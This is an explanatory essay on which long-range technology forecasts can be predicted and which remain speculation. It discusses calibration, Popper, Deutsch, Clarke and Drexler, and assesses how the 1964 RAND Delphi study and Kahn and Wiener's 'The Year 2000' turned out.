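# Which Long-Run Technological Advances Can Be Predicted, and Which Remain Speculation

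## What separates a prediction from a speculation

Long-range technological forecasting means predicting what people will be able to make or do ten or more years from now. Governments, companies and research institutes began doing it regularly after the Second World War. Most of the attention goes to large, old goals: curing the major diseases, living longer, becoming more intelligent and settling other planets.

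"We will cure cancer" is a wish, and nobody could prove it wrong in that form. Cancer is many diseases, and the sentence doesn't specify how many must be cured. A cure might mean that every patient recovers, or that most patients live long enough to die of something else. There is also no date, so a century of failure would not disprove it. A more precise claim, with numbers invented for illustration, is "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2050 the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, will be less than half of its 2025 level." In 2052, a statistician could quickly check whether the rate had fallen that far. But this prediction falls well short of a cure, since nearly half the deaths could remain.

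A prediction is a claim about a checkable outcome, with a date or a probability, that rests on stated evidence. A speculation is a claim about what might happen for which nobody can yet support a date or a probability. Speculations sometimes come true. In a chapter of the 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, reprinted online as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon on ships that one man could steer at great speed, carriages that would move without animals, and flying machines. All three were eventually built, but Bacon had no evidence that they would be, and Clarke calls the passage more an act of faith than of logic.

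### How forecasters keep score

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it concerns. *Predicting the Future* (Treder, 2006) offers the rule of thumb that trust in a forecast should fall as its horizon lengthens. This is a sensible default, although Treder gives no data for it, and astronomers can forecast eclipses accurately centuries ahead. Long forecasts are less reliable when more things can intervene, and some subjects have far fewer of these than others.

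Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty claims, about fourteen should come true. If nineteen do, the forecaster was underconfident. A single forecast is very little evidence of calibration, since a 70% claim should fail three times in ten. Measuring calibration also requires numerical probabilities. In the 1960s, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener graded the innovations on the longest of their three lists "very likely", a phrase that doesn't specify a probability to score. Measuring calibration also takes time, so evidence as long-running as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 25-year study is scarce.

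A base rate is how often things of the same kind have happened before. If health ministries had set forty deadlines for ridding a country of some disease and met eight, 20% would be a reasonable starting estimate for the forty-first, before anyone looked at the details. Most disagreements over base rates are about what counts as "the same kind". For a first crewed landing on Mars, one analyst might count every crewed flight that a space agency scheduled, while another might count only first crewed landings on a new world, of which there has been one.

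Surveys of experts usually report a median and a quartile range. When the answers to "In what year?" are sorted from earliest to latest, the median is the middle answer and the quartile range spans the middle half. Unlike the average, the median can still be calculated when a few respondents answer "never". The quartile range measures only how much the experts disagree, so it can be narrow even when they are all wrong.

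### Five questions to put to a forecast

These are working tests drawn from the forecasting literature. Nobody has proved that they suffice, or worked out how much weight each deserves.

1. Has the forecaster defined the outcome well enough for a stranger to check it?
2. Does known science allow it, and has anyone demonstrated it?
3. Does a measured trend lead to it?
4. Can anyone name and count the unsolved steps?
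5. Who must pay for it, approve it and adopt it?

A prediction must first be defined clearly enough to score. Luu graded the records of several well-known futurists in *futurist predictions* and found Alvin Toffler's "mostly too vague to score".

A demonstration is a working instance at small scale, such as a prototype, a treated animal or a single patient. It shows that something can work, but not that it will work at full scale. Clarke recounts that the mathematician Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic calculating machines by 1819 and received £17,000 from the British government, but showed only a small part of the machine in operation. According to Clarke, precision engineering could not yet produce the cogs that the full machine required. A forecast that the complete engine would run by 1850 would therefore have failed, even though Babbage's science was sound and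 the partial demonstration worked.

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a measured series, such as a cost or a death rate. The philosopher Karl Popper, quoted by Farnam Street, warned that even the most careful observation of one developing caterpillar gives no hint of the butterfly. A series with no known mechanism behind it can change direction at any time. Ignoring trends can also lead to bad forecasts. Soon after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William Pickering reasoned that the power a machine needs rises as the cube of its speed, so if 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour would take 470 horsepower. He concluded that aeroplanes had no hope of racing trains "with our present devices". His arithmetic was right, but he relied on present devices when engines were improving quickly. Clarke (2017), in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident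 predictions*, a reprint from the same 1962 book, notes that Pickering lived to see aircraft reach 400 miles an hour.

The question about money and consent is easy to underrate, but an example from Clarke shows why it matters. At the end of 1945, an atomic bomb weighed about five tons. Anyone could calculate that a rocket able to carry it between continents would weigh around 200 tons, against 14 for the German V-2. American and Soviet planners had the same figures. The Americans all but dropped long-range rockets for nearly five years, until lighter warheads came along, while the Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket. A forecaster could not have predicted these choices from physics alone.

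### The arithmetic of steps

If a goal requires several independent steps to all succeed, its probability is the product of theirs. Five steps with a 70% chance each have only about a 17% chance of all succeeding. People who consider each step separately and find it promising tend to be far more optimistic than that.

The figure moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of reaching the goal |
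|---|---|
| Five independent steps, 70% each | 17% |
| Eight independent steps, 70% each | 6% |
| Two separate routes, each with five such steps | 31% |
| Five steps, with two independent ways to do each one | 62% |
| Five steps that share one cause of success | about 40% |
| Five steps that always succeed or fail together | 70% |

Alternative routes help because the goal fails only if every route fails. Two independent routes, each with a 17% chance of success, both fail about 69% of the time, which leaves a 31% chance that at least one works. Having a spare method for each step helps much more. Two independent methods that each work 70% of the time fail together only 9% of the time, so a five-step route with two such methods at every step has about a 62% chance of success. Fourmilab's *Radical Abundance*, a review of a book on nanotechnology, argues qualitatively that having several possible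 paths to building with atomic precision raises the odds that one of them works.

Suppose a technology depends on five steps, and its field has an even chance of being well funded. Each step has a 95% chance of success with good funding and a 45% chance without it, which averages to 70%. Because all five steps depend on the same funding, they tend to succeed together, and the chance that all five succeed is about 40%, higher than if the steps were independent. Links between steps can also lower that chance, for instance when success at one step draws staff away from the next.

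The eight-step row is the most worrying because a forecaster who names five steps and overlooks three overstates the odds almost threefold. A forecaster can also make a project look hopeless by dividing it into too many steps. For example, twenty steps at 90% each give a total probability of just 12%. Forecasters can guard against this by estimating how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones have succeeded*. Often that probability is close to 100%, which means the step was not a separate hurdle.

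### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

All of this assumes that someone can list the steps. Popper thought that, for logical reasons, nobody could do this for the course of history as a whole. He opposed what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its next stages, and his main example was Marxism. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history.

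The argument depends most on its middle premise. The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper closely, defended it in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could yield useful energy. Predicting the discovery in any detail would have required already making it. Deutsch adds that a forecaster in 1900 who somehow knew nuclear power was coming would naturally have concluded that the world would burn much less fossil fuel and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. That forecast would have missed the environmental movement that later turned against nuclear energy. On this view, moral and political ideas are also knowledge, and they are no easier to foresee.

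Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know things that depend on knowledge that does not yet exist. A good explanation is one that is hard to alter while still accounting for the facts. The physicist Michael Berry retells an example from the 1970s in his 2011 review of Deutsch's book, also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*. A friend of Deutsch's argued that colour television needed the rare element europium for its red phosphor, and that society would therefore split into those who could afford a set and those who could not. The friend had not allowed for other kinds of display.

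Deutsch applies the rule to his own writing. When Walker reminded him of a passage in the book about people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if it said humans would solve the problem within some number of years, it was a prophecy and he should not have put it that way. He would defend the claim that nothing in present biology suggests a law of physics that limits how long people can live. He treats probabilities in the same way. Astronomers can calculate the odds that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they have a good theory of orbits. Deutsch thinks the philosopher Toby Ord has no such theory to support his estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

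That would rule out a large share of long-range forecasting, and there are several replies.

Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, argues that Popper's conclusion rules out only predictions of "the future course of human history", not claims about particular events, under stated conditions, within a stated time. This reading looks right, since Popper himself made general claims about society, for example that a country cannot have full employment without inflation. Masrani also offers a proof that some predictions of human behaviour must succeed, because if all of them were bound to fail, one could reverse each prediction and be right. This argument is weaker, since a sceptic can accept that some forecasts about people are true and still hold that they are true only by luck.

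Another reply is that an outcome can be foreseeable when the path to it is not. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a forum discussion of one of Deutsch's talks, gives an example from chess. Nobody can predict the moves of a program that plays much better than they do, yet they can safely predict that it will beat them. The argument is sound, but it depends on the rules of chess fixing the possible results in advance and on strong programs having a long record of winning. Where a field has a similar record, such as a cost that has fallen for forty years through one unforeseen invention after another, a forecaster can use the same argument. The argument has less support when the goal is one that nobody has ever reached.

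Finally, predictability differs by subject, and Deutsch largely agrees. The orbit of Mars is predictable because it would take an extreme change in human affairs for anyone to move the planet. The future of the atmosphere is harder to predict because people are already changing it. It is therefore useful to ask how much a forecast's outcome depends on knowledge that nobody has. A fall in deaths that requires only wider use of an existing vaccine depends on very little such knowledge.

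Forecasts of distant events can also be tested empirically, and Deutsch's argument does not settle the result. If distant events that forecasters give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, those probabilities carry information, even if there are philosophical objections to how the forecasters arrived at them.

### Clarke's two errors

Clarke came at the problem from the other side, by collecting confident statements that something could *not* be done. They fell into two groups.

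A failure of nerve happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine yields fewer than 1,500, and declared the idea of shooting at the Moon "basically impossible". Clarke points out that the fuel can burn near the Earth and pass its energy to a much smaller payload, so the fuel itself does not have to escape. The rocket pioneers had published better figures years before. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would need a million tons of rocket for each pound carried. Clarke puts the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would use most of its fuel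 fighting gravity.

A failure of imagination happens when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light, proved him wrong within decades. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked the idea of harnessing its energy. He died in 1937, and five years later physicists in Chicago started the first chain reaction. Clarke explains that Rutherford had not foreseen a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start.

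A forecaster can correct a failure of nerve by checking the assumptions, but has no similar way to correct a failure of imagination, and Clarke does not blame Comte for failing in this way.

Clarke's evidence is biased, however, because it consists almost entirely of pessimists who were wrong, and one could fill a book with optimists who were wrong too. Clarke's moral, that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they desire it greatly enough, is also hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on a lack of desire. Clarke's own dates were too optimistic. In a lecture around 1970, Clarke said that machines of more than human intelligence would probably exist by 2001, and that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging pictures and text with anyone. Clarke was right about the console, but it didn't reach homes until well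 after 1980.

### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology", proposed exploratory engineering, a method that identifies a possible technology without predicting when it might be built. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes a definition of the method as exploring the "timeless implications of known physical law".

The reasoning depends on a difference between science and engineering that Drexler describes in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He accepts Popper's point that scientists cannot know today what they will learn tomorrow. But an engineer does not need new facts, or even exact ones. A bridge stands as long as the stress in its cable stays below the stress that would break it, so the designer can be unsure of both numbers if the gap between them is wide. The method is to start from well-tested laws, design with generous margins,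 and calculate whether the device would work, leaving aside who could manufacture it. For example, while the Voyager probe's cameras were still drawings, scientists predicted the quality of its pictures of Saturn's rings, but what the pictures showed surprised them.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is the favourite precedent for predicting a technology from known science. According to Fourmilab, he had shown from basic principles by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, though he had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) says he lacked the metalworking and engineering skill to make large aerospace vehicles. Leonardo da Vinci's work shows the limit of this method. He understood levers and geometry, and his designs for ball bearings were good, although it took some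 three centuries before anyone could make precise enough parts. His flying machines could never have worked, because nobody in his time had a science of aerodynamics from which to calculate.

Exploratory engineering can show whether known science allows a technology, but not when it will arrive or how people will get there. Drexler argues that the limits set by natural law are predictable, but the path and pace towards them are not. The space shuttle was clearly possible, yet predictions of its first launch and its cost were off by several years and billions of dollars. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman saw that tiny machines might one day assemble molecules to order, but biochemists later learned to make DNA to order through chemical techniques, without such machines.

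Drexler objects to calling projections of this kind "speculative", a word he would keep for guesses about future science. His objection is fair when the claim is only that physics permits a technology. Whether someone will build it is a separate question, and any answer remains speculation until there is evidence about the steps, money and time required.

Drexler's own record supports this. According to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), *Engines of Creation* forecast molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects atom by atom, within 30 years. A commenter on *how and why to read drexler on ai* reports that someone later scored seven futurists' 30-year forecasts from 1995, and that Drexler, who had expected complete assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death and uploaded minds by 2026, came last. None of these exists. Yet his designs do not obviously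 break any physical law, according to Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, whose author is a critic who sees serious practical difficulties in them.

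## Two expert forecasts of the 1960s and how they turned out

Enough time has passed to check most of the dates in two American forecasts of the 1960s, both of which covered medicine, ageing, intelligence and space travel. The earlier one came from the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that began as the research arm of the US Air Force. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts to date inventions up to fifty years ahead. They admitted that there were hardly any tested techniques for doing this, but argued that governments already plan cities, schools and weapons decades ahead on somebody's intuition, so it makes sense to collect informed people's intuitions carefully. They also conceded at the start that the exercise could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, and could at best narrow down the dates of things that one could already extrapolate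 from the present.

### How the Delphi method worked

RAND's technique, called Delphi, consults experts separately through a series of questionnaires instead of bringing them together in a committee. In a committee, a good speaker can sway the others, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. Between questionnaires, the Delphi organisers tell everyone how the group answered, without saying who gave which answer, and each expert can then revise their answers.

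Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were its consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. Panels averaged 14 or 15 replies per round, so a quarter of a panel was only three or four people.

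For the science panel, the rounds went like this:

1. The experts listed inventions that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers boiled the answers down to 49 items.
2. For each item, the experts spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods, ending with "after 2013 or never". From each reply the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance, and then took the median and quartiles of those years.
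3. The organisers announced ten items on which the panel roughly agreed, and invited objections. They chose 17 of the others for more work and reworded some of them. They asked for new dates, and for a reason from anyone whose date fell well outside the main body of answers.
4. The experts saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons, and answered once more.

The answers did converge. Where a panel answered the same question twice, the later quartile range was typically five-eighths as long as the earlier one. Some of the shifts look odd, though. The median date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Advances in pharmacology over a few months cannot explain a 67-year shift. The organisers had reworded the item between rounds, and some panel members had left while others joined, so Gordon and Helmer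 could not say what had moved the date.

Clearer wording did not guarantee a better forecast either. The automation panel began with a loose question about machine intelligence. The organisers then asked instead when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and later added a definition of "understand". With the definition, the quartile range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. At least three-quarters of the panel had therefore given even odds of such a machine by 2000 or earlier, but none existed by then.

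### Two measures of uncertainty

For items with medians up to 2020, Gordon and Helmer found that the quartile range was, on average, about as long as the time until the median. The median also tended to sit a third of the way along the range, because the late answers were more spread out than the early ones. So if the median is *x* years away, the range runs from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x* years away. In their example, an event with a median of 2000, then 36 years away, has a range from 1988 to 2024.

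To measure each expert's own uncertainty, the organisers asked three of the panels for the years by which an event was 50% and 90% likely. The wait until the 90% year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50% year, with most ratios between 1.6 and 2.0. At the typical ratio, an expert who thought an event 50% likely by 2000 would have thought it 90% likely by about 2029.

A ratio of 1.8 between the wait to 90% and the wait to 50% implies quite high confidence. If a breakthrough that had not yet arrived had the same chance of arriving each year, the ratio would be 3.3, and the same expert's 90% date would fall in the 2080s. A ratio of 1.8 better suits a construction project, where the builders know the remaining work and the main doubt is how late they will finish. It was reasonable for a communications satellite, but nobody in 1964 could have listed the work remaining on a drug that slows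 ageing.

The organisers seem to have recognised the difference. They combined the answers into descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100, but said there was no consensus behind the one for 2100 and presented it only as what "a number of thoughtful people regard as conceivable". RAND's own boundary between prediction and speculation therefore fell about 36 years ahead. The description of 2100 included chemical control of ageing and direct links between brains and computers, even though the median dates for both were around 2020.

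### The RAND dates in medicine, ageing, intelligence and space

| Item in the 1964 study | Median date, with quartile range where stated | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Achieved |
| Drugs that raise the level of intelligence | Between 2000 and 2020 | Not achieved |
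| Extending intelligence by linking the brain to a computer | 2020 (1990–never) on the science panel; 2010 (1985–2600) on the automation panel | Links exist, mainly to restore lost movement or speech |
| Chemical control of ageing that adds 50 years to life | 2020 | Not achieved |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Not achieved |
| People landing on Mars | By 2000 | Not achieved |

Some of these dates are inferred from the study's ranking of the science panel's forecasts by median date. The 50 extra years are listed between two items with a median of 2020, and the intelligence drugs are between gene modification, at 2000, and the brain–computer link, at 2020.

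One success out of seven is poor, but some misses are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than others. Even with a well-calibrated panel, about half the events should happen later than their median dates. The dates for ageing and the brain–computer link are also recent, and more than a quarter of the science panel had answered "never" or close to it for the brain–computer link. General immunization is a clearer failure, because its median was thirty years away and, at the study's typical ratio, the panel would have been 90% sure of it by about 2018.

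How well the forecasts did also depends on how they were worded. The science panel expected immunization that would be extensive, though not necessarily universal. Doctors now vaccinate children against many more diseases than in 1964, which might earn the forecast partial credit. But each vaccine still protects against one disease or a small group of them, and nobody has found a biochemical treatment that protects against bacteria and viruses in general. The item on intelligence drugs was much more specific, since it excluded dietary supplements and anything that only sharpened the mind temporarily, such as coffee. Gordon and Helmer thought that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. They had also asked people to date developments outside their own specialities, and had accepted answers from volunteers on other panels.

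On space, by contrast, the panel agreed closely about the near future and was right for several years. It expected a global system of communications satellites in 1968, with a quartile range of 1967 to 1970. Intelsat, an international consortium, completed its worldwide coverage in 1969, the year Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the ranges were narrow for the next fifteen years of space travel, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep.

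The panel's agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because specialists who have all read the same official schedule are not independent sources. Their forecasts held while the United States funded the schedule and failed together when it cut the budget. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since. No law of physics had ruled out a base by 1984, and engineers had already solved the hardest part of the journey. But the forecast depended on what Congress would pay for, and the panel had no special knowledge of that. Its dates for Mars also depended on continued funding.

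### Gene therapy, the forecast that came true

The item on hereditary defects is the one clear success in the table, and records of each round survive. It began as "chemical control over heredity", with a median of 1993 and a quartile range of 1982 to 2033. In the third round the organisers narrowed it to hereditary defects, and the median moved to 2000 and the range shrank to 1989 to 2015. For the last round they specified that the method need only be feasible, whether or not society accepted it, and need only work for some defects. The median stayed at 2000, with a range of 1990 to 2010.

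A minority still thought that it would take longer or never happen. They argued, reasonably, that doctors would have to intervene while the embryo was developing out of reach in the womb, so someone would first have to invent a way to grow a foetus outside the body.

In 1990 American doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy for an inherited disease, in a girl whose immune system lacked a vital enzyme. She also kept taking a replacement enzyme, so it was hard to tell how much the new gene helped. The first convincing result came in 2000, the median forecast year, when a team in Paris reported that it had restored the immune systems of infants with a severe inherited deficiency. Doctors had removed blood-forming cells from the children's bone marrow, used a virus to insert a working gene, and returned the cells. Several of the children later developed leukaemia because the inserted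 DNA had switched on a gene that can cause cancer.

Approved treatments took longer. In 2012, European regulators approved Glybera for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, but its maker let the approval lapse five years later because it sold so poorly. In 2017, American regulators approved Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness. Both treatments supply a working copy of a gene and leave the patient's faulty copy in place, so under a strict definition they might not count as gene modification.

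Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that British and American regulators approved in late 2023, meets even the strict reading. People with the disease make faulty haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and it bends their red cells into rigid crescents that block small vessels. Before birth, everyone makes a different, foetal form of haemoglobin, which a genetic switch later turns down. Doctors collect the patient's blood-forming cells, and technicians disable the switch in them with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The patient has chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow, then receives the edited cells and makes foetal haemoglobin again. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with long enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

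So the forecast came true in 2000 if one successful demonstration is enough, in 2012 if it requires an approved product, and in 2023 if the product has to change the patient's own DNA. Only 2000 falls inside the panel's quartile range. It is also the fairest choice, because the panel had asked about feasibility.

The minority were wrong because the step they named was not necessary. Doctors can remove a patient's blood-forming cells, treat them and put them back, or inject a gene directly into the eye. The objection still applies to defects that do their damage before birth, but success with any one defect in any one tissue was enough to fulfil the forecast as worded.

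This also helps explain how the panel could be right without being able to know the details. In 1964 biologists were still working out the genetic code, and nobody would use CRISPR to edit genes for almost another fifty years, so Deutsch's point about future knowledge applies fully to the method. But biologists already knew that DNA carries heredity, and that a change to a single building block of haemoglobin causes sickle cell disease. They had a definite target, hundreds of similar diseases to choose from, and many conceivable ways of getting a gene into a cell. Because the forecast said only "some", success with a few of those diseases would be enough, whereas "general" immunization would have to work against nearly every infectious disease.

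This was still only one success. The science panel dated 31 items, so a few would probably have happened near their median dates by luck.

### Three lists for the year 2000

Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, another research organisation, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published the book *The Year 2000*. A shorter version appeared that year in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus* from a commission that the sociologist Daniel Bell chaired. In his introduction, Bell warns that there were no reliable forecasting methods, even for technology. A page later, he suggests that prolonging life by controlling ageing "may be at hand".

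Kahn and Wiener made what they called a "surprise-free" projection, mainly by continuing long trends such as urbanisation, rising incomes and the growth of scientific knowledge. They knew that this left out surprises. Looking back at 1900 and 1933, they listed the world wars, the Depression, fascism and the end of the colonial empires, and judged that hardly anyone would have forecast most of these. The method did well on population. Extending current growth would have given 7.2 billion people by 2000, which they adjusted to 6.4 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. Three years earlier, RAND's population panel had expected only 5.1 billion.

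For technology, the book has 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" by 2000, 25 "less likely" ones and 10 "far-out" possibilities. The same goals run through all three lists in stronger and stronger forms:

| Area | Very likely (100 items) | Less likely (25 items) | Far-out (10 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Major reduction in hereditary and congenital defects; better chemical control of some mental illness | Close control of small changes in heredity; effective treatment for most mental illness | Lifetime immunization against practically all diseases |
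| Length of life | Substantial increase in life expectancy, postponed ageing, limited rejuvenation | Major rejuvenation, with life spans of 100 to 150 years | Life expectancy well above 150 years |
| Intelligence | Chemical aids to memory and learning; mechanical and chemical ways to improve analytical ability | Connecting the brain to a computer to raise mental capacity; chemical or biological control of intelligence | Almost complete genetic control, which could include intelligence |
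| Space | Permanent crewed satellites and lunar installations; interplanetary travel | Substantial crewed installations on the Moon or planets | Substantial bases or colonies on the Moon or planets; travel to other stars |

As a ranking, the list has held up well. Nothing in the two right-hand columns had happened by 2000, with the possible exception of the entry on mental illness. The forecasts that came true were in the "very likely" column, and they usually came true in their weakest form. American life expectancy rose from about 70 to 77 years between 1967 and 2000. Crews lived on the Russian space station Mir for most of the 1990s, and the first long-term crew moved into the International Space Station in November 2000. None of the 100 entries mentions cancer, which looks wise given the cancer targets that others began to set four years later.

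The "very likely" column is much weaker as a set of probabilities. It contains lunar installations and postponed ageing, which belong with the items to their right. Several entries also combine an easy claim with hard ones. A judge has to decide whether seven more years of life expectancy make up for the lack of any rejuvenation in the entry on length of life, and whether a station in low orbit makes up for the lack of installations on the Moon in the entry on space.

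### Albright's scoring

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade all 100 "very likely" items on a scale of 1 to 5. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A grade of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant "Okay", 3 ("Not Yet") meant the item might still happen, 4 meant "Oops", and 5 meant "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" An item counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

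About 45% of the items passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. The four lowest-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap and effective defence against ballistic missiles, and nuclear explosives for digging and mining. American engineers had already blasted an enormous crater in the Nevada desert to show that nuclear digging worked, but the problems were radioactive fallout and the public's objections to it.

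The passing standard was fairly strict. If one judge gave an item a 5, at least three of the other seven had to give it the top grade for it to pass. Items that came true late also counted as failures, which is fair for a list that names a year but obscures some near misses. For example, the entry on recoverable boosters for cheaper space launches was wrong in 2000, but SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in 2015 and reused one in 2017. The judges differed a good deal over how many items had come true, especially where the wording was loose. "New techniques for keeping physically fit", for example, could apply to almost any new exercise routine. Muehlhauser adds that, strictly speaking, one should not average grades of this kind, but he doubts that doing so affected the overall picture.

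When the list is split into nine fields, about 80% of the items in computing and communication were correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field, including one that Albright called "Health and Humans". Between a sixth and a fifth of the items concern computing and communication, depending on how one classifies them. If 80% of those were correct and 45% of the whole list was, then a little under 40% of the rest were correct.

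Albright attributes the gap to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computing components were getting cheaper and more capable every year. Lower costs let more people experiment, their inventions created more demand, and that demand funded the next improvement. A forecaster could ask what people would do with cheaper chips without knowing how engineers would make the chips of 1990.

This is probably a large part of the answer, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In *the future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) notes that productivity in most rich countries had grown more slowly since 1970 than in the quarter-century before. On his account, someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than people got, and only in electronics would such a projection have been too low. In 1967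 several fields had long and impressive trends. Passenger aircraft, for instance, had been getting faster for half a century. Most of these trends slowed down, so the length of a trend was a poor guide to whether it would last. The mechanism Albright describes is a better guide, since a faster aircraft costs more to build and fly, while a smaller transistor costs less.

Computing might also have scored well for other reasons. Some of its entries were easy to fulfil. Large companies were already buying computers in 1967, so pervasive business use required only that they keep doing so. Companies can also sell a new electronic product without years of trials in patients. Demand matters as well as cost. Kay says automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but nobody wanted them. Albright's scores can't separate these explanations, because computing differed from medicine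 in all these ways.

### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Whether a score of 45% is good depends on what the forecasters expected. Kahn and Wiener say in the book that for each of the 100 items one could find a responsible opinion that gave it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings of this statement.

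On the harsher one, they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, but about 45 did. That would be extreme overconfidence. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

On the milder reading, they thought 90 to 95 of the items each had a great likelihood, which might mean anything from 65% to 90%. The expected number of successes is then between about 59 and 86, and even the low end is well above 45.

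Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because of the "less likely" list. Kahn and Wiener called its 25 items even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If each of the 100 items was more likely than any of the 25, each of the 100 must have had a probability above 83%.

That inference is a little too neat, because the two lists may well have overlapped at the edges, as hand-compiled lists usually do. But the shorter version in Daedalus supports Muehlhauser more directly. In it, Kahn and Wiener write that innovation in these hundred areas will "almost certainly occur", though the word in the heading over the same list is only "Likely". Innovation in an *area* is also arguably a weaker claim than success with the particular item, but it is hard to find a reading on which 45% would have satisfied them.

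In the same article, Kahn and Wiener say they included the last fifty items partly because they were interesting and partly to show that one can easily produce a hundred innovations that are almost certain and very significant. This may help explain what went wrong, since people who set out to fill a list of a hundred do not usually look for reasons why each item might fail.

In their defense, the book says it does not try to predict particular aspects of the future. Muehlhauser quotes this disclaimer but notes that the book contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions. He is more troubled by the lack of a baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 items, so it is hard to tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. In the same issue of Daedalus, the political scientist Fred Iklé warned that checking whether forecasts come true is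 not enough, because anyone can make plenty of trivial ones that do.

The RAND study can serve as a partial baseline, since its panels had dated some similar items three years earlier. The two forecasts often agree where they overlap. Both, for example, expected some control over the weather before 2000. They differ widely on two items. RAND's science panel gave general immunization even odds by 1994, while Kahn and Wiener placed lifetime immunization against practically all diseases among the far-out possibilities. Kahn and Wiener considered months or years of human hibernation very likely by 2000, but the RAND panel ranked a long-duration coma below an item with a median date of 2600. In both cases the more sceptical group has been right so far.

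## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Two collections of forecasts, the RAND study and *The Year 2000*, are too few to show how much to trust a forecast made decades ahead. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for larger collections on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that has to make such forecasts itself. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, mostly because the forecasts are so hard to score.

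### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check. A forecaster in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how often a forecast must be right to be reliable. Another expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or billions.

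Other forecasts are precise, but nobody recorded the numbers needed to check them. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who tried to check this found counts for other years but had to guess the count for 2000.

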